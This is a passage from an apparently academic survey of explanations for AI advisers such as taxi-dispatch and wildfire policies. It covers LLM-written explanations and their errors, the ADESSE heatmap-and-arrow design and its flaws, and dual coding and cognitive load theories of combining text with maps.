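This method also needs new recordings for every task. For the taxi adviser, a designer would have to record drivers explaining their moves. The resulting text would describe how drivers choose a cell, so it would probably not mention a weather reading that the forecasting network uses but drivers ignore.

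### A language model with an explanation tool

A large language model can write fluently about most tasks without such recordings. The usual approach is to run an explanation tool, then give its output to the language model. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind that answers questions about a trained agent. In the paper's test, the agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and must keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels.

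When a user asks which variable mattered most for the agent's decision at a certain moment, a language model called the coordinator receives the question with descriptions of the available tools and selects a tool and its settings. Here it selects a version of SHAP, which computes the attributions and draws a figure. Another language model, the explainer, receives the question, the figure, guidance on how to read it and a description of the tanks. It writes an interpretation of up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and the user gets both the figure and the text. In a sample answer, the deviation in tank 2 had the largest effect on pump 1 (+5.8), and the deviation in tank 1 had the largest effect on pump 2 (−1.35).

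Other tools handle questions about the future. One simulates what the agent would do next and splits the Q-value by objective and by time:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\bar r_{t,1} + \bar r_{t,2} + \dots + \bar r_{t,K}\right)$$

Each *r* with a bar is the average reward expected for one objective *t* steps from now, and *K* is the number of objectives. In the taxi task, the objectives could be earning money from drop-offs and avoiding empty driving. A user could then read that a move loses two points over the next two steps and earns ten on the third. Three more tools simulate what would have happened with a different action, style (such as more cautious control) or policy.

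With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the coordinator chose the right tool for 96.7% of questions, according to the paper's introduction. The detailed results are 97.5% when the prompt included a few solved examples and 96.6% when it contained only descriptions of the tools. These averages come from ten runs on 90 questions that the researchers prepared for the available tools. Real users might ask vaguer questions. The figures don't measure whether the written interpretations are correct. Kim and colleagues assessed some of these interpretations themselves and did not test the system with users.

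The interpretations go further than the figures. The sample answer adds that the agent is adjusting pump 1 to correct the level in tank 2. This is a reasonable guess about the agent's purpose, but the attributions only show that the deviation influenced the pump.

### How much do language models invent?

Language models sometimes state things that have no basis in their input (hallucination). Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to reduce this by giving the model a compact description of the agent's behaviour. They train a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. For a given state, a program follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and records the conditions it passes. The language model receives these conditions with a description of the task and some example explanations.

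The researchers tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. One type of agent explored every room before clearing any rubble, and another cleared rubble as soon as it found some. The most revealing cases were states in which both types would make the same move. In these states, GPT-4 identified the exploring agent's strategy in 90% of its explanations when given the decision path, but in none when given samples of the agent's states and actions or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the decision path, its explanations usually described an agent that put rescue first, as one would expect from the task description. Each of these percentages is based on only 20 explanations.

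Explanations based on the decision path also contained far less invented content. Giving the language model samples of the agent's past behaviour sometimes led to more invented content than giving it no information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model makes more cautious claims when it has no information.

In a study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move more accurately with path-based text than with text based on samples, a template version of the same path, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. The template result suggests that a literal list of conditions can be hard to use even when it contains the relevant information. Participants did about as well with the path-based text as with explanations by a human expert.

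However, participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented content, as there was no significant relationship between the ones they marked as wrong and the ones that were. The estimate is imprecise, so people may have some ability to spot errors, but it would be unwise to depend on it. Some participants noticed that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much as the accurate one, because it could have been true of a different agent.

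Language models can also write explanations of an agent's whole policy. In *SySLLM* (later retitled *From Actions to Words*), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of each agent moving through small grid worlds. A program turned every observation and action into a caption, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the captions. Six experts watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points on average, and the experts agreed with 82% of the generated points, with partial matches counting as half.

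Some of the remaining 18% may have been true but not visible in two minutes of video, since the language model had a record of 50 episodes. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". This claim had no basis in the data, because the captions recorded what was in view and what the agent did, but not what it checked.

Admoni and colleagues also tested the summaries on 192 people. About three quarters preferred the text to a video summary, but people who read the text and people who watched the video were about equally good at matching a summary to the right agent. For one of the three agents, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

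### Turning a map into words

None of these systems generates its text from the coloured regions of a saliency map. Describing those regions is harder than describing a list of variables, because a program must first name each region.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, do this for image classifiers by choosing regions that are easy to name. Their program divides an image into shapes, some nested inside others. It gives each shape one of eight sizes and one of six types, such as circle, rectangle or elongated. It then estimates Shapley values with the shapes as the players, and uses the same values for the map and the text. The colour at pixel *p* is

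$$H(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat\phi_i\, m_i(p)$$

where *M* is the number of shapes, φ with the subscript *i* is the estimated contribution of shape *i*, and *m* with the same subscript is 1 inside that shape and 0 outside it. The text is a template filled with the most influential shapes. It might state that a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction, while a medium-sized complex shape counts against it.

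The map and the text can appear to disagree even when they are based on the same numbers. Suppose two nested shapes contribute 0.3 each and a separate shape contributes 0.5. The text lists the separate shape first, but the map is brightest where the nested shapes overlap, because their contributions add up to 0.6 there. A designer would have to explain this to users or avoid nested regions.

Prabhakaran and colleagues checked the attributions by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the predicted probability fell. On a standard collection of photographs, it fell faster than with any of the ten other methods they tested. This is indirect evidence for the text, since the sentences name the same shapes, but it doesn't show that the program labelled the shapes correctly. The user study compared only maps, so we don't know whether the sentences help. "A large elongated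 structure" may mean little to someone who wants to know what the object is. A taxi map is easier to describe, because a designer could group its cells into districts that drivers already know by name.

*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing names from an anatomical atlas. Its system classifies brain tumours in scans and draws a heatmap of the areas that influenced the classification. A program lays only the strongest parts of the heatmap over the atlas, which gives a list of brain regions and percentages. A language model turns this list into a medical report.

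The main weakness is that the sample report treats the areas that influenced the prediction as the tumour itself, and discusses symptoms that could follow from "tumor involvement" in each region. These highlighted areas matched the tumours poorly, with an average overlap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the best method, even though the researchers set the cut-off for each scan using the tumour's true outline, which would not be available for a new patient. The report also places the highlighted areas near the brain's surface. The list given to the language model did not include this, so the model probably added it because the predicted type of tumour usually grows there. The researchers scored the reports for vocabulary, readability and coherence, none of which would reveal these problems.

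### When the map is right and the text is wrong

The brain-scan report shows how text can be unfaithful even if the heatmap correctly shows what influenced the classifier. A heatmap shows only which parts of the input mattered, while most sentences add information, such as a direction, a cause or a purpose, that can be wrong.

A common error is to misstate the direction of a feature's effect. In the taxi example, rain had an attribution of −0.10, but many texts about taxis associate rain with high demand, so a language model might write that rain is raising the forecast. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used five language models to explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. They found that certain feature values led the models to make similar plausible but false statements. Some social groups received less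 faithful explanations because they had those feature values more often, but this difference disappeared with a more faithful language model.

A sentence can also add a cause that the adviser never used. "Requests are high because a concert has just ended" might be true, but the forecasting network has no input for events. A driver who reads it may trust the forecast more, assuming that it accounts for the concert, when the network may predict that the rush will continue after the crowd has gone.

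### Checking that the text and the map agree

The most direct safeguard is to generate text only from the computed attributions. Lists and templates do this by design, but a designer has to check text written by a language model. He and Martens (2026) automated this check in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. One language model writes a paragraph about the four most important features, and another extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction.

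In one example, a paragraph about a student gave the wrong value for one feature and the wrong direction for another, and put two features in the wrong order. The comparison detected all these errors. With the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of correction reduced the number of unfaithful paragraphs by 90%.

The check depends on correct extraction. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested an earlier version of it, which caught every paragraph that the researchers had scrambled. It also flagged 8 of 60 other paragraphs, and 7 of these contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. But a check of rank, sign and value would miss the invented concert, because the sentence could still describe the number of requests correctly. A designer would need another rule that rejects any cause that doesn't match an input.

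Another check is to change the features that the text names and run the adviser again. If the text says that rain lowered the forecast, replacing the rain reading with a typical dry value should raise it. But changing one feature at a time can be misleading. In the earlier example of two busy cells, removing either one alone leaves the advice unchanged, so a text that correctly names both would seem wrong. It is therefore better to also change the named features together and compare the effect with that of changing the same number of unnamed features. If the unnamed ones have a larger effect, the text has probably left out something important.

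A designer can also link each phrase to a region of the map. "The busy streets near the station" would refer to a specific set of cells, and a program could check whether their attributions have the direction and rank stated in the text. It could also calculate how much of the map's total weight the named regions cover. If they cover only 30%, the text leaves most of that weight unexplained. Some phrases have no region. The rain reading, for example, may be the same everywhere, so a phrase about it needs a link to an entry in a list instead. If the map shows only the strength of influence, as SARFA's maps do, the program needs the signed attributions to check a claim about direction.

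If the attributions are wrong, the text and the saliency map can match and still both be wrong. Kim and colleagues found an error in their SHAP code, and correcting it slightly changed both the figure and the written explanation. Comparing the original text with the figure would not have revealed the error, because both came from the same faulty numbers. Changing the inputs and running the agent again is a better way to find such errors, since it does not rely on the attributions.

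## How can a heatmap, arrows and text be put together for one piece of advice?

Text and a map can both be computed from the same attributions, so that the text describes the map in words. In ADESSE, Schleibaum and colleagues instead use them to explain different parts of the adviser. A short list of features explains the network's forecast. A heatmap summarises the information that the policy received, and arrows on it show the move the policy would recommend in each cell. A driver can therefore use the list to see why the forecast is high, and the map to see what information the policy received and where the recommended move leads.

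### Labelled cells and feature lists

On the taxi map, A marks the taxi's current cell and B the recommended next cell. C, D, E and F mark the cells the taxi would reach by following the arrows from B. When the driver selects one of these six cells, a list shows the inputs that contributed most to the forecast of requests there. Schleibaum and colleagues suggest showing the top six of the network's 20 inputs.

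The driver has nothing to read unless they doubt the forecast for B and open the list. The drawback is that a driver who isn't suspicious has no reason to select the cell, and without doing so won't find out if the forecast relies on a single busy half hour.

The program ranks the inputs by their Shapley values, calculated with SHAP. SHAP is fast enough here because it explains only a few forecasts at a time, each based on 20 inputs. It was too slow for explaining the adviser as a whole, taking more than two minutes for most of the models that Schleibaum and colleagues tried, so they used LIME to make the saliency maps they compare with ADESSE.

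### The procedure

At every step, the program receives the grid, the taxi's current cell, the inputs and outputs of the forecasting network, and the policy. It then does the following:

1. It starts in the current cell and follows the policy for a limited number of steps. For each cell on this path, it ranks the inputs to the forecast and keeps the top few.
2. For every cell in the grid, it computes an index from the policy's inputs. The index sets the cell's colour.
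3. For every cell, it finds the action that the policy would recommend if the taxi were there. This gives the arrow.
4. For every cell, it computes how much the choice of action matters there, on a scale from 0 to 1. This sets the arrow's shade of grey.
5. It returns the feature lists, the index values, and the arrows with their shades.

Schleibaum and colleagues describe ADESSE as independent of the techniques behind the forecast and the advice. This is true of the lists and the heatmap, but the shading requires Q-values. If a policy outputs only an action, a designer would have to estimate the Q-values separately or leave out the shading.

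### The index for taxis

A designer has to write a new index formula for each task. The taxi formula is

$$\phi_{\text{taxi}}(g) = w\,\frac{d_g}{n_g} + (1-w)\,\frac{d_g}{\bar d}$$

for a cell *g* with *d* predicted requests and *n* available taxis, where *d* with a bar is the average number of predicted requests per cell across the city. A cell without available taxis gets an index of zero. The first term is the number of requests per available taxi, based on a demand–supply ratio that is common in the taxi market. The second term compares the requests in the cell with the city average. The weight *w* determines how much each term counts, and Schleibaum and colleagues set it at 0.75.

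Suppose a cell has six predicted requests and three available taxis, and the city average is two requests per cell. The cell has two requests per taxi and three times the average demand, so its index is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25.

The second term distinguishes busy cells from quiet ones with the same ratio of requests to taxis. A cell with one request and one taxi has an index of 0.875, while a cell with ten of each has an index of 2.0. The darkest red on the map marks an index of zero.

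### The wildfire task

The second task shows how much an index can differ between tasks. An operator flies an aircraft over a burning forest, also represented as a grid. Each step takes 2.5 minutes and an episode lasts 100 steps, or a little over four hours. At each step the aircraft can drop water on its current cell, stay where it is, or move one cell north, south, east or west. Dropping water earns a large reward if much of the surrounding area is burning, but loses 2.5 points if little of it is. Each move loses 1 point.

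The forecasting network predicts each cell's fire risk from its fuel, whether it is burning, and the location of the aircraft. The policy uses this risk, along with the fuel and burning status, to recommend an action. After training, the policy saved 73% of the forest's original fuel from burning.

The index for this task is

$$\phi_{\text{fire}}(g) = \begin{cases} -\theta(g)\cdot\mu(g) & \text{if cell } g \text{ is burning} \\ (1-\theta(g))\cdot(1-\mu(g)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

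where θ(*g*) is the fuel level and μ(*g*) is the predicted risk, both between 0 and 1. A burning cell with a fuel level of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5 has an index of −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. If the same cell were not burning, its index would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The colours run from dark red at −1, for a severe fire, to dark green at 1, for a cell that is safe because it has no fuel and no predicted risk.

The feature lists are less useful here than in the taxi task because the forecast depends on so few inputs that there is little to rank, and the heatmap already reflects the fuel and burning status.

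### Arrows and their shades

To draw an arrow in a cell, the program runs the policy as if the taxi were there:

$$a(g) = \arg\max_{\alpha}\, Q(\sigma_t[g], \alpha)$$

Here σ*ₜ* is everything the policy receives at time *t*, including the taxi's location, and σ*ₜ*[*g*] is the same information with the taxi moved to cell *g* and the predicted requests and available taxis unchanged. The formula picks the action α with the highest Q-value. The resulting arrows are a policy-level explanation, and they remain useful to a driver who ignores the advice and ends up elsewhere. An arrow can only represent a move, so staying put or dropping water needs a different symbol.

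The shade of an arrow depends on how important the decision is in that cell. Schleibaum and colleagues took their measure from *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), in which a trained agent teaches a beginner by suggesting actions. The teacher can give advice only a limited number of times. Games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when a single move can win or lose the game, so it makes sense to save the advice for the tense moments. Torrey and Taylor identify them by subtracting the lowest Q-value in a state from the highest. For a cell *g* on ADESSE's map, this is

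$$I(g) = Q_{\text{high}}(g) - Q_{\text{low}}(g)$$

where the two terms are the highest and lowest Q-values among the actions available in that cell. If all actions have the same Q-value, the importance is zero, because it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to earlier work by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was. They calculated it with the teacher's Q-values instead of the learner's, which makes it a better measure of how much the decision matters.

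ADESSE then rescales the importance to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\delta(g) = \frac{I(g) - I_{\text{low}}}{I_{\text{high}} - I_{\text{low}}}$$

where the subscripts mark the lowest and highest importance of any cell in the grid. If importance ranges from 2 to 9, a cell with an importance of 4 gets a value of 2/7, or 0.29, and therefore a fairly light arrow. The most important cell gets the darkest one.

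### Analysis: what the colours can hide

The index formulas lead to several problems that Schleibaum and colleagues do not discuss. The taxi and wildfire numbers in these examples are invented.

The heatmap shows quantities in the task, not their influence on the policy, and the two can differ greatly. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which an agent picks a number *a* between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of

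$$R = 100 \times S_2 + a \times S_1$$

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ also lie between −1 and 1. *S*₂ accounts for most of the reward, but the agent cannot change that part. The best action depends only on whether *S*₁ is positive or negative. A map coloured by *S*₂ would draw attention to something that has no effect on the agent's choice. Similarly, demand across the whole city may largely determine what a taxi driver earns in a shift without affecting which way the driver should go next.

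This matters most when the policy has a fault. Suppose a training error makes the policy ignore the number of available taxis. The heatmap would look the same as for a sound policy, so the driver would see colours that reflect competition and might assume that the advice does too. A saliency map for available taxis would be blank, which would reveal the fault.

The arrows provide some protection, since many of them would point towards crowded cells with a low index. But an arrow towards a low-index cell can be good advice, for example if the cell is on the way to a better one.

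The rule for cells without available taxis is a more serious problem. It avoids dividing by zero, but it gives such a cell an index of zero even if many people there want a taxi. The table shows what happens in a cell with six requests as the available taxis leave, with the city average still at two requests per cell. The last column shows a possible correction, which adds one to the number of taxis to represent the driver's arrival.

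| Available taxis | ADESSE's index | Index with one taxi added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.25 |

ADESSE's index rises as competition falls, but drops to zero when the last competing taxi leaves. A cell with six possible passengers and no other taxis is then the same dark red as a cell with no requests. A driver who trusts the colours would avoid it, even when the policy rightly recommends going there.

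The designers chose the weight of 0.75, and a different weight can change which of two cells looks better. With a weight of 0.75, a cell with six requests and three taxis scores 2.25, and a cell with three requests and one taxi scores 2.63. With a weight of 0.5, the first scores 2.5 and the second 2.25. The policy does not use this weight, so the advice would be the same in both cases.

The wildfire index has a similar problem near the middle of its scale. An unburnt cell with a fuel level of 0.9 and a risk of 0.9 scores 0.01, while a burning cell with a fuel level of 0.05 and a risk of 0.2 scores −0.01. The two cells would have almost the same colour, although the first is dense forest that will probably catch fire and the second has almost nothing left to burn.

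The colours also don't show where dropping water is worthwhile, because the reward depends on how much of the surrounding area is burning. Two burning cells with the same fuel and risk have the same index, but dropping water might earn a large reward in a cell in the middle of a big fire and lose 2.5 points in an isolated one. The operator has to judge this from the neighbouring cells.

### Analysis: when a dark arrow misleads

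If three actions in a cell have Q-values of 12, 11.5 and 3, the importance is 12 − 3 = 9, which may well give a dark arrow. But the best two actions are almost equally good, and a driver who chose the second would lose only half a point. If the Q-values in another cell are 12, 9 and 8.5, the importance is only 3.5 and the arrow is lighter, even though a driver who didn't follow the advice would lose at least 3 points.

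The importance measure made more sense in its original setting. Torrey and Taylor's student was a beginner that might try any action, including the worst, and it had three possible actions in one task and at most four in the other. An experienced taxi driver would rarely consider the worst move. The driver also has at least 17 options (staying put, or moving one or two cells in any of eight directions), and one terrible option is enough to make the importance high.

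Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the same formula to choose which moments of an agent's play to show people. They warned that it might not make sense in tasks with many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, ran into this problem in Ms. Pacman, where the agent had nine actions, some of which overlapped. Two of the three agents they trained clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrarily low. Huber, Weitz and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, and Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, adopted their version.

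*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists other measures, including the difference between the best action and the average. Another measure, which does not require Q-values, is based on how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The table shows the results of the three measures that use Q-values for the example.

| Measure | Q-values of 12, 11.5 and 3 | Q-values of 12, 9 and 8.5 |
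|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 9 | 3.5 |
| Highest minus average | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Highest minus second-highest | 0.5 | 3 |

Only the last measure gives the second cell a darker arrow. But it would not work well for a taxi either, because many of its moves are nearly the same. If moving one cell north and moving two cells north are almost equally good, the difference between them is close to zero, so the arrow would be light even if every other direction were much worse.

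It might be more useful to let the driver select an alternative move and compare its Q-value with that of the advised move, because the driver is likely to want to know how much worse another move would be. But Q-values are only the agent's estimates, and a difference between them may not last. Amitai and Amir describe two driving agents that disagree about whether to overtake on the left or the right. Each rates the other's choice as poor, but they end up in the same place a few steps later. Amitai and Amir therefore compare the states that the agents reach after several steps.

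The rescaling can also mislead. The darkest arrow marks the most important cell in the grid at that step, however small the stakes are. If importance ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 at one step and from 2 to 9 at the next, both maps can have the same shades. A single extreme cell can make all the others look trivial. With values of 2, 3, 4 and 50, the first three arrows are almost equally light. A fixed scale in points would solve both problems, but designers would have to choose its range in advance.

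### Analysis: a path through a frozen city

The arrows from A to F do not account for how the city will change, although they look like a planned route. The taxi would reach F 50 minutes from now, but the network forecasts requests only for the next ten minutes. The arrow from E to F shows what the policy would recommend if the taxi were at E now. By the time the driver reaches E, a theatre may have emptied and other taxis may have arrived, and the adviser may recommend something quite different.

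The feature lists have the same limitation. The list for F explains the forecast for that cell in the next ten minutes, not for the time the taxi would arrive. The path also leaves out the pickup the driver is hoping for. If a passenger gets in at B, the taxi goes wherever the passenger wants, and the rest of the path no longer applies.

Fires can change quickly too, and the wildfire task is also complicated by its forecasting network, which uses the aircraft's location as an input. To draw an arrow in another cell, the program changes the location in the policy's input but keeps the forecast made for the real location. The policy therefore receives a combination that might never occur if the aircraft were in that cell.

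A designer could partly solve this by forecasting several steps ahead. In the taxi task, a program could treat the first forecast as the new current requests, move the earlier request counts back by ten minutes and run the network again. It would also have to predict where the available taxis will be. Errors would build up because each forecast would rely on earlier ones. A simpler option is to draw the later arrows differently, such as with dotted lines, and tell the driver that the path assumes no change in conditions. Fainter arrows wouldn't work because shade already represents importance in ADESSE.

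### Size and speed compared with LIME

Schleibaum and colleagues compared ADESSE with LIME on grids of four sizes in each task. They ran both methods on a laptop and averaged the time per explanation over ten runs.

| Task and grid | Size with LIME | Size with ADESSE | Seconds with LIME | Seconds with ADESSE | LIME's time divided by ADESSE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 10 × 10 | 0.71K | 0.24K | 7.2 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
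| Taxi, 20 × 20 | 2.81K | 0.84K | 10.0 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Taxi, 40 × 40 | 11.21K | 3.24K | 18.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Taxi, 80 × 80 | 44.81K | 12.84K | 41.2 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| Wildfire, 10 × 10 | 0.30K | 0.24K | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Wildfire, 20 × 20 | 1.20K | 0.84K | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Wildfire, 40 × 40 | 4.80K | 3.24K | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Wildfire, 80 × 80 | 19.20K | 12.84K | 8.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

K stands for thousands of elements, but the paper does not define an element. ADESSE's size is always two elements per cell, presumably the cell's colour and its arrow, plus 40. LIME's size is seven elements per cell plus 10 in the taxi task and three per cell in the wildfire task. LIME therefore has 2,810 elements for the 20-by-20 taxi grid, more than the 2,000 coloured cells in its five saliency maps.

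ADESSE's explanations are smaller than LIME's mainly because ADESSE replaces one map per input with a single index. The LIME explanation is about 3.5 times as large on the bigger grids in the taxi task and about 1.5 times as large in the wildfire task. The comparison also depends on how designers use LIME, since a LIME explanation with only the ten most influential cells would be much smaller than either of these.

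The number of elements in an explanation is at best a rough guide to how hard it is to read. An arrow takes more interpretation than a coloured cell because it has both a direction and a shade. But drivers can ignore most of the arrows, since only a few lie on their route.

The speed advantage shrinks as the grid grows, from 8 times to 1.6 times in the taxi task. This is probably because ADESSE runs the policy once for every cell to draw the arrows, and each run takes longer on a larger grid. Schleibaum and colleagues write that ADESSE needs only a few seconds for all the models they tested, but it took 25.5 seconds on the largest taxi grid. That is acceptable when the driver decides every ten minutes, but it could be too slow for a task with more frequent decisions.

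Drawing fewer arrows would help. In five steps, or 50 minutes, a taxi can reach only cells up to ten rows and ten columns away. These are at most 441 of the 6,400 cells on the largest grid, so the program could leave out the other arrows without removing anything the driver needs in that time.

### What the design assumes

Schleibaum and colleagues assume that the adviser is honest and seeks the highest expected return, and that the task takes place on a grid with discrete states and actions.

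The assumption about honesty matters because the explanation might not reveal a conflict of interest. For example, a taxi company might train the policy to send some drivers to quiet districts so that customers there don't have to wait. The arrows would correctly show where the policy sends drivers, and the heatmap would correctly show little demand there. But a driver could easily mistake the advice for a clever route to a better cell, because the explanation doesn't state the policy's goal.

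The assumption about grids rules out many tasks where people might want advice. Schleibaum and colleagues mention insulin dosing for people with diabetes as a possible next step. The adviser would have the same two parts, a network that predicts blood glucose and a policy that recommends a dose, but most of the explanation would need a new design.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025), the state consists of the glucose reading, its rate of change and the patient's carbohydrate intake, so there is no existing map to overlay with a heatmap. A designer could plot glucose on one axis and its rate of change on the other, then colour each point by the recommended dose. Carbohydrate intake would have to stay at its current value, so the plot would show the policy only for that intake.

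Moving the patient to another point on this picture is also harder than moving a taxi to another cell. Glucose sensors lag behind blood glucose, and injected insulin can take hours to act and clear, so one reading is not enough to choose a dose. The controller in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) therefore receives the past hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals. Changing only the current reading could create an impossible patient, such as one whose glucose is dangerously low now but was very high five minutes ago, and the policy's recommendation for that patient would mean little.

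Neither way of measuring importance would work as it stands, because a dose can take any value within a range. The worst option would often be a dangerous overdose, so subtracting its Q-value would make every decision seem extremely important. Subtracting the second-highest Q-value wouldn't help, because some doses are always so close to the best one that the difference is practically zero. It would be more sensible to compare the recommended dose with the patient's usual dose.

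The path would also require a simulation. A single taxi has little effect on demand across the city, so keeping the forecast fixed for a few steps is an acceptable simplification. An insulin dose is meant to change the patient's glucose, so a picture that keeps glucose fixed would leave out the purpose of the advice.

Dong and colleagues, who include one of ADESSE's designers, use curves over time instead of a map. Their program starts from a recorded hour of glucose readings and doses, and looks for a different series of doses that would have led to a better result with as little change as possible. It measures the change as

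$$D = \sum_{i} \frac{|x_i - y_i|}{x_i + c}$$

where *x* is an original dose, *y* is its replacement and *c* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changes count relative to the original dose. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units adds about 0.5 to the total, while raising one from 0.20 to 0.21 adds about 0.05. The user sees the original and alternative curves for glucose and insulin together. In one example, the alternative raised the total reward for the hour from 12.8 to 13.7. It also followed a medical rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

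These curves show how a past hour could have gone better, but not why an adviser recommends a particular dose now. A designer could adapt the idea by simulating the next hour twice, once with the recommended dose and once with the patient's usual one. The patient could then see the expected consequences of both. A short list of features could still explain the glucose forecast.

Designers can also simplify the actions so that methods for discrete tasks work again. *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing* (2024) describes a policy for prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A technique called action forging pushes the policy towards using fewer different doses. With only a few doses, a designer could mark each region of a chart with the recommended dose and meaningfully compare the best two. Because action forging changes the policy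 to make it easier to explain, the designers would also have to check that the restricted set of doses treats patients as well as the full range.

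## Why might words and a heatmap be easier to use together?

A heatmap suits information about places. A taxi driver can see at a glance which districts are busy and compare dozens of cells, whereas a list of all 400 index values would be almost useless. Text can add what the map leaves out, such as the reason for a high forecast or whether rain raised or lowered it. It can also give comparisons ("north should earn ten points more than east") and conditions ("go there only if you also plan to follow the next arrow"), which are hard to show with colours alone.

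Some information is easier to understand as text even when a picture could show it. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) asked 293 people to imagine using a weather app to decide whether to leave a friend's lemon tree outside overnight, and a sleep-tracking app that advised them to get up earlier. Some participants read a short text about how each app arrived at its output, such as how many degrees the temperature forecast might be off. Others saw this information as a graph, with a band around the predicted temperature, and a control group saw neither.

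On a multiple-choice question about how each app worked, the text group's share of correct answers was 24 percentage points higher than the control group's and 13 points higher than the graph group's. The graph group did not do significantly better than the control group. People were also more satisfied with the text. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs may have been hard to read. Nobody saw the text and graph together, and the researchers recommend testing a combination next.

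### Dual coding

Dual coding theory, which Allan Paivio proposed in 1971, is one of several psychological theories about why words and pictures might work well together. It holds that the mind has one system for words and another for images and other nonverbal information. Clark and Paivio (1991) explain in *Dual Coding Theory and Education* that people generally process words one after another, while a mental image can hold many parts of a scene at once in their spatial arrangement. Links between the two systems let people name what they see and picture what they read. For example, the word "Canada" can bring to mind the country's outline on a map.

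The theory predicts that people remember something better if they store it both as words and as an image, because either memory can be enough to recall it. For example, if each memory independently has a 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people do two tasks at once. They make more mistakes or work more slowly when both tasks are verbal or both are spatial than when one is verbal and the other spatial. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dual Coding and Common Coding Theories of Memory* notes that psychologists still disagree about how to interpret these experiments. Rival theories hold that the mind stores all memories in a single format.

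The theory suggests that an adviser should use words the driver can picture. "The streets near the station" should work better than "cells with a high demand–supply ratio". Clark and Paivio describe a 1952 experiment in which a researcher rewrote history passages in more vivid words, such as changing England being "in control" of the seas to "sweeping the seas". University students understood the vivid versions better, although the new words were less familiar.

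However, dual coding is mainly a theory of memory, and a driver who can look at the screen again has little to remember. Combining words and a heatmap might help more when the driver has to keep the advice in mind while watching the road.

### Cognitive load and split attention

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task or display demands. Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently thinking about. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998) argue that all conscious thinking takes place in working memory and that all but the simplest activities appear to overwhelm it.

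Part of the load comes from the task itself. To judge a recommended move, a taxi driver has to consider the likely requests, the competing taxis and the next move together, because they depend on one another. The display can add unnecessary load, for instance if the driver has to work out which of five maps shows the competing taxis.

One common source of unnecessary load is split attention, which occurs when people have to combine information from separate places. *Nine Ways to Reduce Cognitive Load in Multimedia Learning* (Mayer and Moreno, 2003) describes a student watching an animation about lightning with an explanation printed at the bottom of the screen. The student can't read and watch at the same time, and so misses some of the animation. If the text and picture are in separate windows and only one fits on the screen, the student must also remember one while looking at the other.

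A set of saliency maps can split the driver's attention even without text, because the driver has to compare the same cell across several maps. A single heatmap avoids this, but a list of inputs in a distant corner of the screen would split attention again.

### How large are the effects?

Richard Mayer's cognitive theory of multimedia learning combines ideas from both theories. It assumes that people have separate channels for words and pictures, that each channel can process only a little information at once, and that people learn by selecting information, organising it and connecting it with what they know. Mayer and others have tested many design principles based on the theory, and four of them apply directly to an adviser's display.

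The table shows their effects on learning in standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, an effect of 0.63 means the average person with the better design scores higher than about 74% of people with the other design. The figures from Mayer's research group are in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2024). The wider figures are from *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022), an overview of 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies.

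| Principle | Recommendation | Mayer's group | Wider reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial contiguity | Put words next to the part of the picture they describe | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Signalling | Mark the important parts, for example with arrows or highlights | 0.69 | 0.43 |
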